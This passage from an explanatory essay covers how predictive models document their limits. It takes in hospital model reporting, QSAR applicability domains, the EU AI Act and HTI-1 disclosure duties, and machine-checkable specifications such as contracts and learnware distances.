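Documentation can be incomplete even where mistakes could do serious harm, as in hospitals. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined the documents for 12 models used in hospitals, all from one company. They combined 15 sets of expert guidelines into a list of 220 items that a developer should report. The median model's documents covered 39% of these items.

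Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), an article about an earlier version of the study, identifies the company as Epic, which also developed the sepsis model that did much worse in hospitals than its published figures suggested. The documents were good on basics such as a model's purpose, its training data and how Epic had measured its accuracy. But only a third of the models had results from outside their training setting, and few had information on whether performance changes over time. Hospitals need both to judge whether a model will work for their own patients.

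The 39% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because no single guideline includes all 220 items, and the documents typically reported about half the items in any one guideline. Some items also matter far more than others. Epic's published AUROC for the sepsis model would count as a completed item, despite the definition of sepsis used to calculate it.

Chemistry is a better test of whether official expectations help, because the OECD has included a defined applicability domain in its principles for QSAR models since 2004. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) covers 86 models, published between 2010 and 2024, that predict whether chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system. The developers explicitly defined a domain for 54 of them but not for the other 32 (37%). They measured accuracy on chemicals outside the training set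 much more consistently, for 83 of the 86 models.

Some of the 32 omissions are less serious than they seem. Four of the models cover only polychlorinated biphenyls or closely related compounds, a small family of industrial chemicals, so their scope is obviously limited to that family. Another nine came from one paper, whose developers compared their training chemicals with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs after building the models. Because one paper can contribute many models, the percentage partly reflects the habits of a few teams.

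If a chemical model's documentation omits its domain of validity, a user could still calculate leverages or distances to the nearest training chemicals without the developer's help, because the data behind all these models are available. Users of a general-purpose language model usually can't do similar calculations because they don't have its training data.

The share of chemical models that have a domain (63%) and the share of model cards that mention out-of-scope uses (60%) measure different things. A chemical model's domain is normally a calculation that puts any given molecule inside or outside, whereas the entry in a model card may be a single sentence about misuse. An official principle has probably helped to make this calculation a normal part of chemical modelling, though the calculation is also much easier when a model uses few descriptors, as many of these do.

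### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider has to supply instructions for use that include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that users can expect, with the measure used and the circumstances that may affect it
- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
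- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to follow these instructions. These rules go further than a voluntary model card because they link an accuracy figure to the conditions that change it and require the user to respect the limits. But they don't prescribe a format or require numerical limits. A provider might comply by writing that accuracy may fall in poor lighting, without giving a lux value or the size of the fall.

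These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. There is therefore no evidence yet on how specific the instructions will be.

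Surveys of public model cards are a poor guide to future compliance with the EU AI Act. Mamirov and colleagues based their scorecard on Annex IV, which describes a technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities and doesn't have to publish. Article 13 governs what users receive.

In the United States, a federal health department rule known as HTI-1 requires similar disclosures for predictive tools that come with certified health-record software. Since January 2025, developers of such software have had to give users 31 items of information about each tool they supply, including the intended patients, the inputs, measures of accuracy, and the tasks, situations or populations for which users should be cautious. The caution about populations is close to a domain of validity. The rule covers the kind of tool Epic supplies.

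Developers who have no external validation to report can still comply with the rule by stating that the information isn't available. A hospital would at least learn that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in its rules for health-record software.

### Specifications that software can check

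All these documents depend on someone reading them and remembering the limits when using the model. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024), in *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 39 proposals for documenting AI and found that 78% relied on people filling in forms by hand. Several groups have proposed specifications that software could read or enforce.

Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing model cards in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label, so that regulators and researchers can compare many models automatically. But a program that can read a limit can't always check it. If a card gives a minimum length of 100 tokens, software can reject a shorter text before it reaches the model, but it can only display a sentence about fully automated moderation.

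According to Arnold and colleagues, Gong and co-authors proposed in 2023 that model cards should include contracts like those programmers have long used. A contract states pre-conditions, which must hold before anyone uses the model, and post-conditions, which should hold afterwards. For example, every time a function calculates a square root, a program can check that the input isn't negative (the pre-condition) and that the result multiplied by itself gives the input (the post-condition).

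A program could check pre-conditions for a pneumonia detector, such as a minimum image size, an adult patient and a scanner from an approved list, if the image file includes the patient's age and the scanner's name. The natural post-condition is a correct diagnosis, which a program can't check for a single patient. As with conformal coverage, the hospital could check only a rate over many patients, for example that the model misses at most 10% of pneumonia cases.

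Selling the model and its hardware together makes the operating conditions easier to specify. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) proposes datasheets for sensors with a built-in model, including measurements of how the surroundings affect the whole device's accuracy. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023) develops the format, with sections for physical characteristics and compliance with industry standards. Since the manufacturer chooses the camera, it can test the finished device at different light levels and publish a working range in lux. The smile detector's developers couldn't do this for every camera their users might own.

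Learnware, which the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed in 2016, replaces the written description with a statistical one. Developers submit a trained model with a specification of the data it suits, and software compares that specification with a user's data to find suitable models. In one version, the specification is a small set of weighted artificial points that stands in for the training data, so the developer doesn't have to share the data themselves. The software then calculates a distance between the two populations:

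d² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are cases from the model's population, y and y′ are cases from the user's, and k measures the similarity of two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 if they are very different. A common choice for a single input is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls.

Suppose age is the only input and σ is 10 years. One model comes from a clinic where every patient is 40, another from a clinic where every patient is 70, and the user's patients are all 45. The similarity between 40 and 45 is 0.88, so d² for the first model is 1 − 2 × 0.88 + 1 = 0.24. The similarity between 70 and 45 is 0.04, so d² for the second model is about 1.9, and the software recommends the first model.

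This check doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a sentence. However, it compares populations, so it can't show whether the model is suitable for a particular patient. It also compares only inputs, so it would miss a difference in how two hospitals define sepsis. As with the distances that chemists use, someone would still have to measure how much error corresponds to a value of 0.24.
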